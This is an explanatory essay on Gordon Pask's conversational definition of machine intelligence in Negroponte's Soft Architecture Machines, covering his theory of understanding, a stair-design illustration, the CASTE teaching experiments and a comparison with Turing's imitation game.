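# Gordon Pask's essay on machine intelligence in Nicholas Negroponte's Soft Architecture Machines

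## What is the essay, and how did it come to open Negroponte's book?

Gordon Pask (1928–1996), a British cybernetician, wrote the introduction to "Aspects of Machine Intelligence", the first chapter of Nicholas Negroponte's *Soft Architecture Machines* (1975). Negroponte, an architect at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the rest of the chapter. In the book, he asked how far computers might take over the design of buildings. In his essay, on pages 7 to 31, Pask held that intelligence is a property that an outside observer ascribes to a conversation, and only when the dialogue shows understanding.

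The essay is an odd introduction, in which Pask says little about buildings. He begins with a reading list in artificial intelligence and cybernetics, and assumes the reader knows what computer programs can do. He then gives what he calls a "personal and possibly idiosyncratic" view of when people may properly call something artificially intelligent. He defends this definition in twelve numbered sections with ten hand-drawn diagrams, most of them abstract pictures he calls ikons. He also applies it to the "architecture machine", the name Negroponte's laboratory gave to a computer that would work with a person as a partner in design.

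### Pask and cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, after the Greek word for a steersman. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the result of each action to correct the next. The architect Ensar Temizel (2022), in *Reclaiming Machine Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on Pask's dealings with architects, traces the field to wartime research on anti-aircraft guns and to a 1943 paper in which Wiener and two colleagues used feedback to explain purposeful behaviour in organisms and machines. Artificial intelligence followed in the 1950s, and Temizel describes it as a challenge to cybernetics, with its own programme for simulating intelligence in machines.

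Pask came to the subject as a student at Cambridge and made his living from it outside the universities. In 1953 he founded a private laboratory, System Research Ltd, with his future wife Elizabeth and his Cambridge friend Robin McKinnon-Wood. He took a doctorate in psychology in 1964, and from 1968 he was also a part-time professor of cybernetics at Brunel University. By 1972 he had more than a hundred publications. Teaching machines, adaptive systems and human learning recur in the titles listed in the bibliography *Gordon Pask Publications* (2023).

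Pask's Musicolour, from the early 1950s, was a light show that responded to a live musician. The sound of the instrument moved coloured filters in front of spotlamps, and the thresholds at which the machine responded changed during the performance. If the player stayed too long in one range of pitches, the lights responded less and less until the player tried something else. The musician and the machine thus each changed how the other behaved. Temizel sees in Musicolour the main features of conversation theory, Pask's account of how people come to understand a topic by explaining it to each other, which he published at length some twenty years later. His SAKI, a keyboard trainer of the later 1950s, put adaptation to commercial use by adjusting its exercises to the trainee's performance.

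Pask dates the essay's view of intelligence to the late 1950s and bases it on a series of his own publications from 1959 onwards, most of which report experimental data. He places his theory in a school of thought that Warren McCulloch encouraged. McCulloch had devised the first artificial model of a neuron with Walter Pitts in 1943. Pask acknowledges a large debt to McCulloch's "redundancy of potential command", the idea that control in a nervous system passes to whichever part holds the information that matters at the moment. He writes that the theory also resembles the work of Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. The resemblance is clearest in the role Pask gives the observer. Von Foerster thought it nonsense to demand that a description contain nothing of the person who makes it, and Pask's definition makes intelligence depend on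 someone's judgement.

### The Architecture Machine Group

By 1972 Pask had also spent most of a decade among architects. He chaired the cybernetics committee of the Fun Palace, a project by the architect Cedric Price and the theatre director Joan Littlewood for a building that would adapt to its visitors. He also lectured at the Architectural Association, a school in London. In a 1969 article he argued that architects had been designing systems since the nineteenth century without a general theory of what they were doing, and he proposed cybernetics as that theory. On this view, a house was an environment with which the inhabitant cooperates. In Pask's papers in Vienna, Temizel found letters from 1972 between Pask and Negroponte, some of them about a research visit to MIT by one of Pask's students.

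Negroponte could offer an institution, the Architecture Machine Group, which he and Leon Groisser had founded at MIT in 1967. The laboratory was part of a school of architecture, but students and staff in electrical engineering kept it running. It built its own cluster of inexpensive minicomputers, with some homemade parts. Its money came in small, overlapping grants from the National Science Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, and others. The group became the MIT Media Lab in 1985.

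One of its experiments, SEEK, was shown at the Jewish Museum in New York in 1970. A computer-controlled device kept five hundred two-inch cubes in a strict rectangular arrangement while a colony of gerbils knocked them about. If a cube was slightly askew, the machine straightened it. If the gerbils had pushed a cube a long way, the machine straightened it in its new position, on the assumption that they wanted it there. The gerbils therefore partly determined the layout. SEEK was a crude example of how Negroponte wanted to use computers in architecture, to make surroundings that respond to the people who live in them without a professional as intermediary. He describes his book's theme as "antiarchitect", though not opposed to architecture.

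Negroponte wanted the architecture machine to do far more than tidy blocks. He modelled the partnership on two professionals who are also good friends. The acid test he proposes in his preface is whether he could have the same relation with a machine that he had with Groisser. A theory of conversation was obviously useful for that goal.

### Titles and dates

Negroponte signed his preface on the Greek island of Patmos in August 1972. In an author's note, he explains that he finished writing that summer and had the text on paper tape by the autumn, but the book did not appear until 1975. He admits with some embarrassment that automation, particularly computerised typesetting, caused most of the delay. The printed copyright page gives the date as 1975, while the publisher's online edition of Negroponte's *Soft Architecture Machines* (1976) gives the following year. The text changed in the meantime,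 since the introduction refers to "the actual Architecture Machine of 1974".

Pask's essay is titled "Artificial Intelligence – a Preface and a Theory", though Negroponte's book does not print the title. *Gordon Pask Publications* lists the essay under that name, dates it 1973 and places it in a volume called *Machine Intelligence in Design*, evidently an earlier name for Negroponte's book. Paul Pangaro, who worked with Pask and keeps an archive of his writings, uses the same title in the *Pask Collection* (2018), where he files the essay among the more demanding papers. The latest works Pask cites are from 1972, so he probably wrote the essay in that year or the next.

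Guests also introduce the other three chapters. Steven Coons introduces the one on computer graphics, the architect Yona Friedman the one on letting inhabitants design for themselves, and Sean Wellesley-Miller the one on intelligent environments. These chapters rely on the one Pask introduces, because Negroponte's whole programme depended on machine intelligence.

### Why a design computer should need intelligence

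A computer needs no intelligence to check a structure or work out the cost of a building, and Negroponte grants that computers are good for such chores. But around 1968 he had come to think that computer-aided architecture without machine intelligence would do harm, because the machine would not understand what it was aiding. *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*, an earlier article by Negroponte, starts from a related puzzle about authorship. If a designer gives a machine step-by-step instructions, the solution is plainly the designer's, but it is less clear whose it is when the instructions only tell the machine how to look for a method.

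In the 1975 book Negroponte gives two reasons, both peculiar to architecture as he sees it. The first, which he calls "context dependency", is that any design rule will fail somewhere, or produce a disaster, if applied blindly, and that no one can write down the exceptions in advance because the context is not there to point at. In an example he borrows from the engineer Avery Johnson, "Get undressed" means one thing in a doctor's office and another in the back seat of a car. The context is what people make of the situation, given their experience and state of mind, and not the office or the car itself. Negroponte calls context a property that an observer or a participant ascribes, which is close to Pask's wording about intelligence. Negroponte is arguing here against Jay Forrester, whose computer model of urban growth was supposed to work for New York, Calcutta or a gold rush camp once someone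 had changed the parameters. Negroponte doubted that adding feedback loops would ever capture the cultural differences between such places.

The second reason is that the brief for a building never contains everything the architect needs. The architect fills in some of the rest through research, some through experience and guesswork, and some "randomly, playfully, whimsically, personally". Negroponte thought this was why architects tend to do their best work late in life, since it takes years to see enough situations to cope with badly specified ones. The designer of a bottle opener, by contrast, has nearly all the facts. A machine that helped design buildings would need something like an architect's intuition. Negroponte believed it could acquire this only over time, as people do, and that each machine would turn out different.

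Negroponte admits that none of his group's results yet displayed intelligent behaviour "in any sense", and that every project in the book "does something badly that humans do well".

### Two ways to build an intelligent machine

Negroponte remarks that in 1968 one could read everything in English on artificial intelligence within a month, and that when he was writing it took about six months. He sorts this literature into two approaches.

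One approach was to put knowledge into the machine directly, both facts and methods for handling them, to save it the time humanity had spent discovering them. Negroponte associates this approach with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the leading figures in artificial intelligence at MIT. They held that it was more productive to study how people understand what others tell them than what people discover for themselves. They expected that once researchers knew how to construct the right kind of descriptions, programs could construct them too, and the problem of learning would "vanish". The approach suited playing games, proving theorems and recognizing patterns, because a programmer can divide these tasks into parts and easily check whether the program has succeeded. Negroponte's example is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each of the ten letters stands for a different digit.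 There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the digits, and a good program finds the answer without trying them all.

The rival approach was to give the machine the ability and the desire to learn. Its adherents experimented with dialogue and expected the machine to fumble, make mistakes and observe itself. Negroponte places Pask in this camp through the idea of "sprouts", Pask's word for the growing points that a conversation puts out as it turns to a topic. The sample question for this approach is how anyone recognises a gesture or appreciates a joke, given a time, a culture and a history. Negroponte argues that built-in knowledge cannot answer it, because what that knowledge means to a person keeps changing, and that researchers cannot cut the problem into manageable pieces, because the context lies in the whole situation.

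Negroponte clearly sympathizes with learning through dialogue, but he is uncomfortable with its record. He writes that it had lost credibility because "it has produced very few results", and that some of the scientists who went looking for meaning and context had given up. The dominant work in both artificial intelligence and computer-aided architecture followed the other approach. This is in some tension with Pask's appeal to more than a decade of experiments, but may not contradict it, because Pask's data came largely from people learning with the help of machines. He learned a good deal from that data about conversation and learning, but much less about how to build a computer that understands a joke.

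In the preface, Negroponte reports that he had witnessed, but not resolved, the same deep philosophical split between two sets of influences on him. He shared Minsky and Papert's interest in intelligence and learning, but seriously wondered about their emphasis on problem solving, the manipulation of symbols and systems of description. He shared Warren Brodey and Avery Johnson's interest in "soft robots", but saw "no evidence of progress or even potential" in that work. Pask is one of five friends he thanks for helping turn contradictory arguments into complementary approaches.

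### A preface in another language

Negroponte introduces the essay as "one of the most definitive statements on artificial intelligence since Turing's", meaning Alan Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed judging a machine by its answers in a written exchange. He adds that Pask has a rigour he himself often lacks. Negroponte was praising a friend and guest contributor, and the rest of the chapter gives his verdict only modest support, since he adopts Pask's word "sprouts" but makes little other use of Pask's theoretical apparatus.

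Negroponte also warns the reader of a "disconcerting disparity" between Pask's cybernetic vocabulary and his own "loose jargon", which he leaves the reader "to enjoy or to ignore". The disparity extends beyond vocabulary to the role of an observer. A few pages after the essay, Negroponte gives two reasons why theories of language had failed to help computers. One is that researchers treated language from the point of view of an external observer overseeing a conversation. Pask's definition of intelligence requires such an observer. Negroponte does not try to reconcile the two positions, but they are less opposed than they sound, because Pask's observer only judges whether understanding has occurred, and the understanding itself belongs to the participants.

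## What did Pask mean by intelligence?

By Pask's definition, an external observer ascribes intelligence to a conversation if, and only if, the dialogue shows understanding. He warns that the main words of this one-sentence definition need careful attention, and he uses most of his essay in Negroponte's book to work out what they mean.

The words "ascribes" and "conversation" in Pask's definition depart furthest from ordinary usage. Pask calls an exchange intelligent, whereas people usually apply the word to a person or a program and think of intelligence as something inside it that a test might measure. Even if a chess program wins every game it plays, under his definition nobody has grounds for calling anything intelligent until someone has discussed chess with the program.

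The external observer describes this exchange in his own language, L*, usually scientific English. The participants use a restricted language, L, which need not consist of words. *Conversation Theory* (Pask, 1976) allows graphic symbols, provided that L has real questions and commands and can refer to "I" and "you" as well as to objects.

Because Pask writes "if, and only if", the observer has little discretion. He cannot withhold the verdict because one participant is a machine, or grant it because the conversation is eloquent. His verdict also covers only the topic discussed on that occasion, so two people might converse intelligently about stairs but not about drains. The definition therefore depends on what Pask means by understanding, and to explain that, he must first say who or what the participants are.

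### M Individuals and P Individuals

Pask distinguishes two kinds of stable thing that an observer can pick out. One is the M Individual, short for "mechanical individual", which has a place in space and time. An observer can study it with the methods of physics or behaviourist psychology, as something that passes from one state to another. A human body, a rat and a particular computer are all M Individuals.

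A P Individual, or "psychological individual", is an organisation of procedures that keeps reproducing itself and usually evolves as it does so. Pask's examples include a person's personality, a character in a play, a role in society, a government, a culture and a persistent idea. Hamlet is the same P Individual whichever actor plays him.

The two kinds often don't match one to one. A single brain can run several P Individuals, as when someone argues both sides of a decision in their head, and one P Individual can run in many brains at once, as a political faction does. *P-Individual*, a short note on Paul Pangaro's website, describes a P Individual as a point of view held by one person or by a group, and adds that Pask himself certainly had many. Pask thought such overlaps were everywhere in ordinary conversation, because people share stable concepts and society as a whole holds many of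 their memories. A conversation can therefore have more or fewer participants than there are bodies in the room. And since a P Individual consists of procedures, its definition doesn't require a particular sort of body to run them.

Pask uses "self-replicating" in an abstract sense rather than a biological one. He takes it from the theory of reproducing automata, which the mathematician John von Neumann began by working out how an automaton could build a copy of itself from a description. The Swedish systems theorist Lars Löfgren developed the theory, and his most recent work on it when Pask wrote was *Relative explanations of systems* (1972). *From Idea to Reality*, a historical account of self-reproducing machines, distinguishes logical self-reproduction, which happens in software, from physical self-reproduction, which has to work with real parts. Pask's sense is close to the logical kind.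 As a P Individual's procedures run, they produce the same procedures again rather than offspring, so its organisation is still there the next time someone talks to it.

Pask thinks bodies are also stable because they are replicated, through biology and the laws of nature. Observers can usually ignore this because it does not affect what they are studying. They cannot ignore replication in a P Individual, because Pask later identifies understanding with the reproduction of procedures.

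Löfgren's earlier work connects the two ideas. In *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, Löfgren (1968) observed that someone who has studied an object long enough to reproduce or model it can be said to have understood the properties that the model captures. Explaining a machine means describing how to make it from given parts, and explaining a theorem means finding a proof of it from the axioms. If explaining something is a way of reproducing it, then a conversation made up of explanations may also be a process of reproduction.

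### From topic to understanding

The domain, R, is Pask's term for the whole field that participants in a conversation may discuss, and D(R) is its description in their language. The domain might cover part of architecture, geometry or mechanics. On each occasion the participants discuss one topic within it, Ri, which Pask treats as a relation. For example, the way a flight of steps must fit the height between two floors is a topic, but "stair" on its own is not.

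For Pask, a concept is a procedure that brings about the topic relation. Someone may carry it out physically, by building a model, or mentally, by working out a solution. In *What is conversation theory?*, the education researcher Manning (2021) contrasts this with the idea that a concept is a representation stored in the brain like a file in a cabinet. He compares Pask's concept to a cycle that psychologists call TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. A system checks whether a condition holds, acts if it does not, checks again, and stops once it does.

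Memory is also a procedure, one that reproduces the concept. In Pask's sense, a person remembers how to solve a problem by being able to construct the solution procedure again, whereas in everyday speech remembering can mean keeping a record, as with a telephone number.

For Pask, to understand a topic is to have both the concept and the memory of it. Both must belong to a self-replicating organisation, which he calls a P Individual, so an unconnected concept and memory would not amount to understanding. He later played down the novelty of this view, remarking in his 1976 book that well-informed educators already thought of understanding as some kind of reproduction and that his group had only specified which kind.

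### Two levels of language

If a memory is a procedure that produces procedures, an observer describing a learner soon ends up writing about programs that write themselves and procedures that question themselves. Pask avoids this technical difficulty by dividing the participants' language into two levels, L0 and L1. At L0 they talk about bringing about a relation, and at L1 they talk about learning or constructing ways to bring it about. A concept therefore belongs to L0 and a memory to L1.

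Commands and questions differ between L0 and L1, as Manning illustrates with examples from Pask's 1975 monograph *Conversation, Cognition and Learning*. In L0, the command is "solve a problem" and a question calls for an explanation. In L1, the command is "learn to solve a problem" and a question asks how the other participant constructed the solution.

The description of the domain splits in the same way. D0(R) sets out what the participants may do, and D1(R) sets out what they may know or learn.

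Later writers have given the levels simpler names. Manning, following Pask's colleague Bernard Scott, calls them "how" and "why". Pangaro, in a guide to the essay's diagrams, calls them "method" and "goal". "Why" is a little misleading for the essay itself, because an L1 question about a stair concerns how the speaker became able to design it, rather than the reasons for wanting one.

### The conversational paradigm

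Pask combines the two participants and the two levels in a diagram he calls the conversational paradigm. A vertical line separates participant A on the left from participant B on the right, and a horizontal line separates L1 above from L0 below. Each of the four spaces contains a box representing a procedure, so each participant has one procedure in L0 that deals with the topic and another in L1 that can rebuild the first.

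The links within a participant are causal: A's upper procedure operates on A's lower one according to a hypothesis and gets back a description that may or may not confirm it. When this loop is complete, the participant can reproduce the procedure. A cannot run B's procedures, so the links across the vertical line are inferential. A has to infer what B is doing from what B says, which leaves room for choice. Other lines to the description of the domain show which topic the participants are considering. Pask adds that one can attach more boxes on either side to show as much of a mind as one likes.

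Pangaro (1989), in *The Architecture of Conversation Theory*, distinguishes the vertical links from the horizontal ones. In a vertical link, one process controls another and treats it as an "it", as when a manager orders work and reads the report on the results. In a horizontal link, two parties address each other as "I" and "you", and each has a say in the outcome. A listener hears about a goal and a method, reconstructs both, and checks whether they fit each other.

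But Pangaro departs from the essay when he calls a system intelligent if its vertical loops all work, meaning that the system feeds results back, compares them with the goal and makes corrections. This test is much weaker than Pask's, which also requires links between participants. A well-run warehouse could pass Pangaro's test without any discussion between participants.

### The four conditions

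Pask can now say what an observer should look for in a dialogue. A understands the topic if four conditions hold together:

- B can ask A to explain the topic. Before the occasion ends, A's answer comes to match some explanation that B could have given to the same question, and A could have asked B that question.
- B can ask A how A knows, or is learning, to explain the topic. Here too the answer comes to match one that B could have given, and A could have asked the question.
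- The possible explanations of the topic all lie within D0(R).
- The possible explanations of how A knows all lie within D1(R).

A's answer to the first question expresses a concept, and A's answer to the second expresses a memory. The last two conditions follow from Pask's decision to keep the domain fixed, which lets an observer tell whether an answer is about the topic.

The wording is more permissive than it looks, because A's answer only has to match *some* explanation B could have given, and Pask notes that there may be infinitely many ways to learn a topic. But A must also be able to ask the question, which makes the requirement stricter than an ordinary examination, where a pupil only has to answer.

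### An illustration: the stair

A design example, which is not Pask's, shows how the conditions work. A designer, A, and a machine, B, discuss a stair that must rise 2.8 m within a length of at most 4 m. Both accept that no riser (the vertical part of a step) may exceed 180 mm and that each tread (the flat part) should be 250 mm deep. The topic is how the height, the available length and the steps are related.

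The designer's concept is a procedure for setting out the stair with 16 risers of 175 mm, which add up to 2.8 m, and 15 treads of 250 mm, which take up 3.75 m. The upper floor serves as the last tread, so there is one fewer tread than risers. If the machine asks for an explanation of the stair, the designer can give these figures and show that they fit. The answer meets the first condition if the machine has a procedure that yields such an explanation and the designer could have asked the machine the same question.

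Next the machine asks how the designer arrived at 16 risers. The designer replies that 2.8 m divided by 180 mm is a little over 15, which rounds up to 16, and that the number of treads and the total length follow from that. This rule is the memory, because it can rebuild the procedure when circumstances change. If the height becomes 3.0 m, the rule gives 17 risers of about 176 mm and 16 treads, and the stair takes up exactly 4.0 m. The answer meets the second condition if the machine could have derived the stair in the same way.

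Both answers also have to stay within the domain. An explanation in terms of risers, treads and lengths lies within D0(R), and one in terms of the height limit and the division lies within D1(R). If the designer said that 16 was a lucky number, the answer might be sincere, but it would fall outside what the participants had agreed to discuss.

Now suppose that the designer has only memorised the figures from an old drawing. Their first answer is the same as before and still matches the machine's. When asked how they know, they can only point to the drawing, which does not match any derivation the machine could give. If the height to the upper floor is changed to 3.0 m, the memorised 16 risers of 175 mm stop 200 mm short. The designer remembers the figures perfectly in the everyday sense, but in Pask's sense they have no memory of the topic and so do not understand it.

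A designer can arrive at a different stair by a different derivation and still meet the conditions, as long as the machine could have produced both too. For example, the designer might begin with the length, find that 4 m has room for 16 treads, and divide the 2.8 m height by 17 risers to get about 165 mm each. A machine with only one way to design a stair would make a poor partner because it would reject good answers.

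### The sprout

Pask holds that a sprout, the growing point of a conversation, is a new P Individual. In the example, it consists of the designer's two procedures for the stair and the machine's two, joined by the questions and explanations that pass between them. Each explanation helps the other side reproduce a procedure, so the whole is self-replicating, as Pask requires of a P Individual. He claims that a dialogue has a sprout if and only if it meets the four conditions.

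A's half of the sprout must be able to reproduce itself both with B's help and within A, who must be a P Individual apart from the exchange. Pask allows the same for B but does not require it. The designer should therefore still be able to design stairs once the machine is off, but the machine need not have a mental life outside the conversation.

Answers rarely match at once, and Pask calls the process learning until all the conditions are satisfied. The designer with the old drawing may begin with only the figures, fail at 3.0 m, try dividing the height by various numbers, and have the rule by the end of the occasion. These mistakes do not count against understanding, because the procedure develops through them. For the same reason, the second condition allows A to explain how A "is currently learning" as well as how A knows.

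### Is the definition circular?

Pask says that a conversation involves at least one P Individual, that people recognise P Individuals by the existence of conversations, and that a conversation is itself a P Individual. Deciding whether a machine is a real participant therefore seems to require already knowing whether the exchange is a real conversation, and vice versa.

Pask admits the circularity and replies that it is "quite deliberate". The dialogue takes the form of explanations, he argues, and these explanations are the reproduction of the sprout. This reply came naturally to a cybernetician. Glanville (2001), in *And he was magic*, treats circular processes as central to cybernetics and considers Pask's great contribution to be taking the interaction within them seriously. But Pask's intent does not by itself excuse the circularity, because a circular process differs from a circular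 definition. A thermostat and a room affect each other in a loop, but we can define a thermostat without mentioning that particular room.

Löfgren considered pairs of entities that reproduce each other, a structure much like Pask's sprout. He showed that a standard form of set theory cannot prove that such pairs exist, but that one can add them to it without contradiction. Pask's circle therefore need not be incoherent. Still, a consistent theory may not be true of anything, and Löfgren's result means that one has to assume that such pairs exist, or assume something that implies it.

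The four conditions are a better defence against the charge of circularity, because an observer can apply them without first deciding whether the designer is a P Individual. He can record the answers, change the height to 3.0 m and see whether the explanations still match. This seems to me a sufficient reply for someone who wants to apply the definition.

It is less satisfying as a proof that there is a self-replicating organisation behind the answers. The conditions concern what A and B *could* have asked or answered, but a record contains only what they did ask and answer. A designer who had memorised both stairs and a plausible story about the division would pass until the machine tried a third height. More questions make such a trick harder to sustain, but no finite number can rule it out. Pask claims only that one can demonstrate in the abstract that such systems exist. He writes that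 whether participants can appreciate the understanding his diagrams depict is "a matter of experience".

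## Why did Pask define intelligence through a conversation, and could a machine hold both sides?

A correct result does not reveal the procedure behind it. A designer who copied a stair from an old drawing and one who worked it out both arrive at 16 risers, and an observer who sees only the stair cannot tell which method was used. Pask defines understanding in terms of procedures, so he needs a situation that reveals them. Explanations do this, but someone has to ask for them, and under his four conditions whoever asks must be able to answer the same questions. An observer therefore needs at least two participants and a topic. In the essay, Pask calls a conversation "the minimal situation" for a meaningful psychological experiment.

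In his 1976 book *Conversation Theory*, Pask supports this by criticizing experimental psychology. In the classical experiment, the experimenter isolates a person, applies a stimulus and records the response. Pask argues that the better experimenters isolate and control the person, the less they learn about conscious thinking, until they learn almost nothing. In his view, they learn most from a suitable dialogue that someone else watches from outside.

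Pask proposes this but hasn't measured it, and it has partial exceptions. An experimenter could give both designers a new floor height without speaking and check whose stair still fits. This would expose the copyist, but it wouldn't show how the other designer had derived the rule. Pask has a good case that conversation gives the richest evidence of understanding, though his case is weaker if he means the only evidence.

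### The contract

Most conversations happen in ordinary language, without anyone planning to study them. The observer then speaks the same language as the people he is judging, and Pask thinks this will leave him "hard pressed" to stay impartial. Interviewing the learner is no better, because the questions interrupt the learning and the experimenter becomes part of what he wanted to watch.

Pask's solution is to separate the two jobs. The observer briefs an agent, who may be a person or a machine, and then looks on while the agent talks. He arranges this by a contract with the other participant, which has six clauses:

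- (a) The participant will speak only the restricted language L.
- (b) Both sides will interpret L by reference to an agreed domain, such as part of architecture or geometry.
- (c) The participant will play a role, called A, with the aims that go with it. A might be a designer who wants to carry out a particular design.
- (d) A will converse in L with another participant, B, and pursue some goal on each occasion.
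- (e) The observer will choose an L rich enough for the questions, commands and answers this requires.
- (f) The observer will supply B, and will devise B so that the other participant can really play the role of A.

When Pask later refers to "clause (6)", he evidently means (f), which requires the most work. To supply a designer with a suitable partner, the observer needs an unambiguous model of what the designer may do and learn.

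Only A has to agree to the contract, so A must understand a description of the experiment as well as the subject under discussion. Pask says that any stable entity able to do this may be a party, though he generally expects a human being or a group. B does not have to agree to anything because the observer provides B, so a machine can take B's place even if it could not take A's.

### The interface and the rat

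One brain can run several P Individuals, so a person who argues with themselves about a stair may be having a conversation in Pask's sense. But no observer can judge that conversation, because nobody can record it. Pask therefore requires the boundary between A and B to coincide with a physical boundary between two M Individuals, at a definite place where the observer can attach recording equipment. If A runs in the designer's brain and B in the computer, every question and answer has to cross that boundary. If part of B were in the designer's head, the record would have gaps.

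A physical interface is not enough for a conversation, however. Pask gives the example of a laboratory rat and its box, which interact across an interface when the rat presses a lever and the box delivers food. An observer can log every press and pellet, but the rat and the box only react to each other, whereas the participants in a conversation exchange questions and explanations in L. The rat may have learned a great deal, but it cannot explain to the box how to get food or ask it anything, and the box could not answer. A person pressing the same lever for the same pellets could not do so either, so the rat's failure here is little evidence about its mind.

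Designers also act on things while they talk, so Pask adds a separate box to his scheme for a shared environment, with its own interface. In the stair example, it might hold a drawing that both participants can see and alter. If the designer shortens a tread, the drawing changes by cause and effect, much as the rat's lever releases food. The state of the drawing is relevant to the conversation only when it exemplifies the relation they are discussing.

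### From interviewer to machine

Two people meet Pask's requirements most easily, provided that one of them is a skilled interviewer. In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) reports experiments with such a method, called teachback, in which the student has to explain the topic back. He recruited 62 students from two polytechnics and taught them subjects that included the menstrual cycle and the classification of an imaginary species. Some sessions required real explanations, while others followed the same procedure but required only correct answers.

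Pask then compared each student's later teachback score with the earlier one. Among the first 32 students, group averages were 99% to 109% of the earlier score after real teachback, and 38% to 57% after the dummy version. This fits Pask's idea that people remember a topic by being able to reconstruct it. But the later test also asked for explanations, so students who had practised giving them had an advantage.

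An interviewer who follows fixed rules about what to ask next is carrying out a heuristic, a procedure for steering the conversation, and a machine can do the same. Pask mechanised the interviewer because he found that human interviewers could not obey precise instructions, cover a large subject and record everything. Doing so also forced him to establish which parts of the job a machine could do. In the journal *Enacting Cybernetics*, Tilak et al. describe the resulting devices as "surrogate participants".

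### CASTE

Pask's main evidence for a mechanical partner came from CASTE, the Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment. Before a student could use it, someone had to divide the subject into topics and map them. An "entailment structure" showed the many ways a student could derive one topic from others. For each topic, a "behaviour graph" set out what the student could do to model or explain it. The entailment structure corresponds to the essay's D1(R), which describes what the participants may know, and the behaviour graphs correspond to D0(R), which describes what they may do.

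The student explored the map, chose a topic to aim for and worked on the topics beneath it, with demonstrations from the machine. The machine counted a topic as understood only when the student had explained it, typically by building a working model, and shown how it followed from other topics. These two requirements correspond to the two questions in Pask's definition. The record showed which topics the student had explored, aimed for and understood, and in what order.

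Pask summarises several experiments in which students learned probability theory on CASTE. He had found that some students, the "holists", worked on many topics at once, while "serialists" finished one before starting the next. Eight students taught by a fixed strategy that suited their type averaged 61% on a later test, while students taught by the opposite strategy averaged about 31%. Ten students left to find their own way averaged 52%, and their scores varied very widely. Another ten averaged 96% when the machine adapted its advice to each student and kept the student's uncertainty within limits.

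The adaptive version was by far the best, and the difference is large even for such small groups. But none of these comparisons included a human tutor, so they don't show that CASTE was as good as one.

Another experiment is more directly relevant to the definition because it varied whether students had to explain what they learned. It used INTUITION, a related system that Pask took into schools. Eleven A-level students who had to explain every topic averaged 96.5% on a written test. Ten students had the same map of the subject but only had to answer six to eight multiple-choice questions on each topic. They averaged 67.7% and took longer, about 12 minutes per topic compared with 9.

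Pask links his two requirements to two ways in which learning goes wrong. "Globetrotting" is making empty or mistaken comparisons, as when a student says that a termites' nest is like an anthill and an anthill is like a city, but cannot say what organisation they share. Having to explain the topic prevents this. "Improvidence" is failing to use a real connection. For example, a student who understands electrical oscillators learns about mechanical ones from scratch, although the same equations govern both. Having to derive one topic from another discourages this. These are good reasons to keep both requirements, whatever one thinks of Pask's definition.

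CASTE is much weaker evidence that a machine can understand. A person had mapped the domain in advance, and the machine checked the student's work against that map. It did not need to learn probability theory or defend its own route through the subject. Pask puts quotation marks around "participant" when he describes such a device, and says that the student "talks to himself" through it. On that description, CASTE made one person's thinking visible and helped to direct it, but it was hardly a second mind. This arrangement still meets the essay's requirements, because only A must exist independently as a P Individual.

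### Agreement and truth

One objection to Pask's reliance on matching explanations is that two participants can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the designer and the machine both believe that a stair needs as many treads as risers. For a height of 2.8 m they agree on 16 of each and a length of 4.0 m, and each can explain and derive the figure as the other would. The stair actually has 15 treads and takes up 3.75 m. If the height rises to 3.0 m, they will agree that the stair needs 17 treads and 4.25 m, and reject it even though it would have fitted exactly into 4.0 m.

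Pask could appeal to the fixed domain. If its description states that the upper floor serves as the last tread, the shared mistake falls outside the domain and the conversation fails the test. But whoever wrote the description may also be wrong.

A better reply is that Pask set out to define intelligence, not knowledge. Medieval astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could explain to each other where a planet would appear and how they had worked it out. Their conversation was clearly intelligent. The participants in Pask's conversation can also test their agreement by building the stair. His definition survives the objection, but people can "understand" something in his sense and still be wrong.

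### Turing's game

Pask says that his conversation has much in common with Turing's imitation game but is not identical to it, and he leaves the reader to compare them. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to decide which is which. Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

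In both Turing's test and Pask's scheme, someone reaches a verdict from an exchange of messages without looking inside the machine. But Turing's interrogator also asks the questions, so he acts as both B and the observer. He judges the machine, whereas Pask's observer judges the conversation.

Turing's game depends on deception, because the machine has to pass for a person. Turing suggested that it should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect answers would give it away. Pask's machine doesn't have to pass for a person. CASTE would have lost the imitation game at once, yet it could take part in a conversation that Pask's observer would call intelligent. A program could also win Turing's game through charm and evasion but fail Pask's test as soon as B asked how it knew something.

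Turing came closer to Pask elsewhere in the same 1950 paper. He said that examiners already use a version of the game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Pask's second question is meant to test the same thing.

### The observer's position

Negroponte partly blamed the failures of language research on the standpoint of the external observer, and Pask gives his judge that same standpoint. The best defence of Pask is that the contract separates the observer's job from the participant's. Pask agrees that someone who only watches behaviour will miss most of what matters, so he puts a participant into the conversation. The observer relies on what the participants draw out of each other.

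Negroponte's complaint applies more strongly to the contract itself. Pask's observer chooses the language L, fixes the domain and supplies one of the speakers. These steps make the conversation easier to judge, but they also remove much of the context that Negroponte thought gave words their meaning. "Get undressed" would be unambiguous in L because the contract had already settled the situation. The resulting conversation is much more restricted than the one Negroponte wanted to have with his machine.

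### Machines on both sides

Pask calls the intelligence of a conversation between a person and a machine "partially artificial". For it to be fully artificial, both sides would have to be machines, and Pask had already built a system that seemed to fit. *Computing Conversation*, a lecture on Pangaro's website, describes Eucrates, a 1958 system in which a "teacher" machine tried to train a "pupil" machine made of neural nets. Its control panel had knobs marked "awareness" and "obstinacy". The lecture treats exchanges between Pask's machines as a form of conversation. The essay's test is stricter, because a pupil can respond to training without being able to explain what it has learned or question its teacher.

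At the end of the essay, Pask requires each side of the conversation to be able to take the other as its environment, so that the whole system observes itself. Joining two machines by a wire is not enough. In his ordinary scheme, a person outside the conversation distinguishes the participants from their surroundings and decides what counts as understanding. In a fully artificial system, the participants would have to do some of this themselves. CASTE, which used a map drawn up by someone else, was far from meeting this demanding condition.

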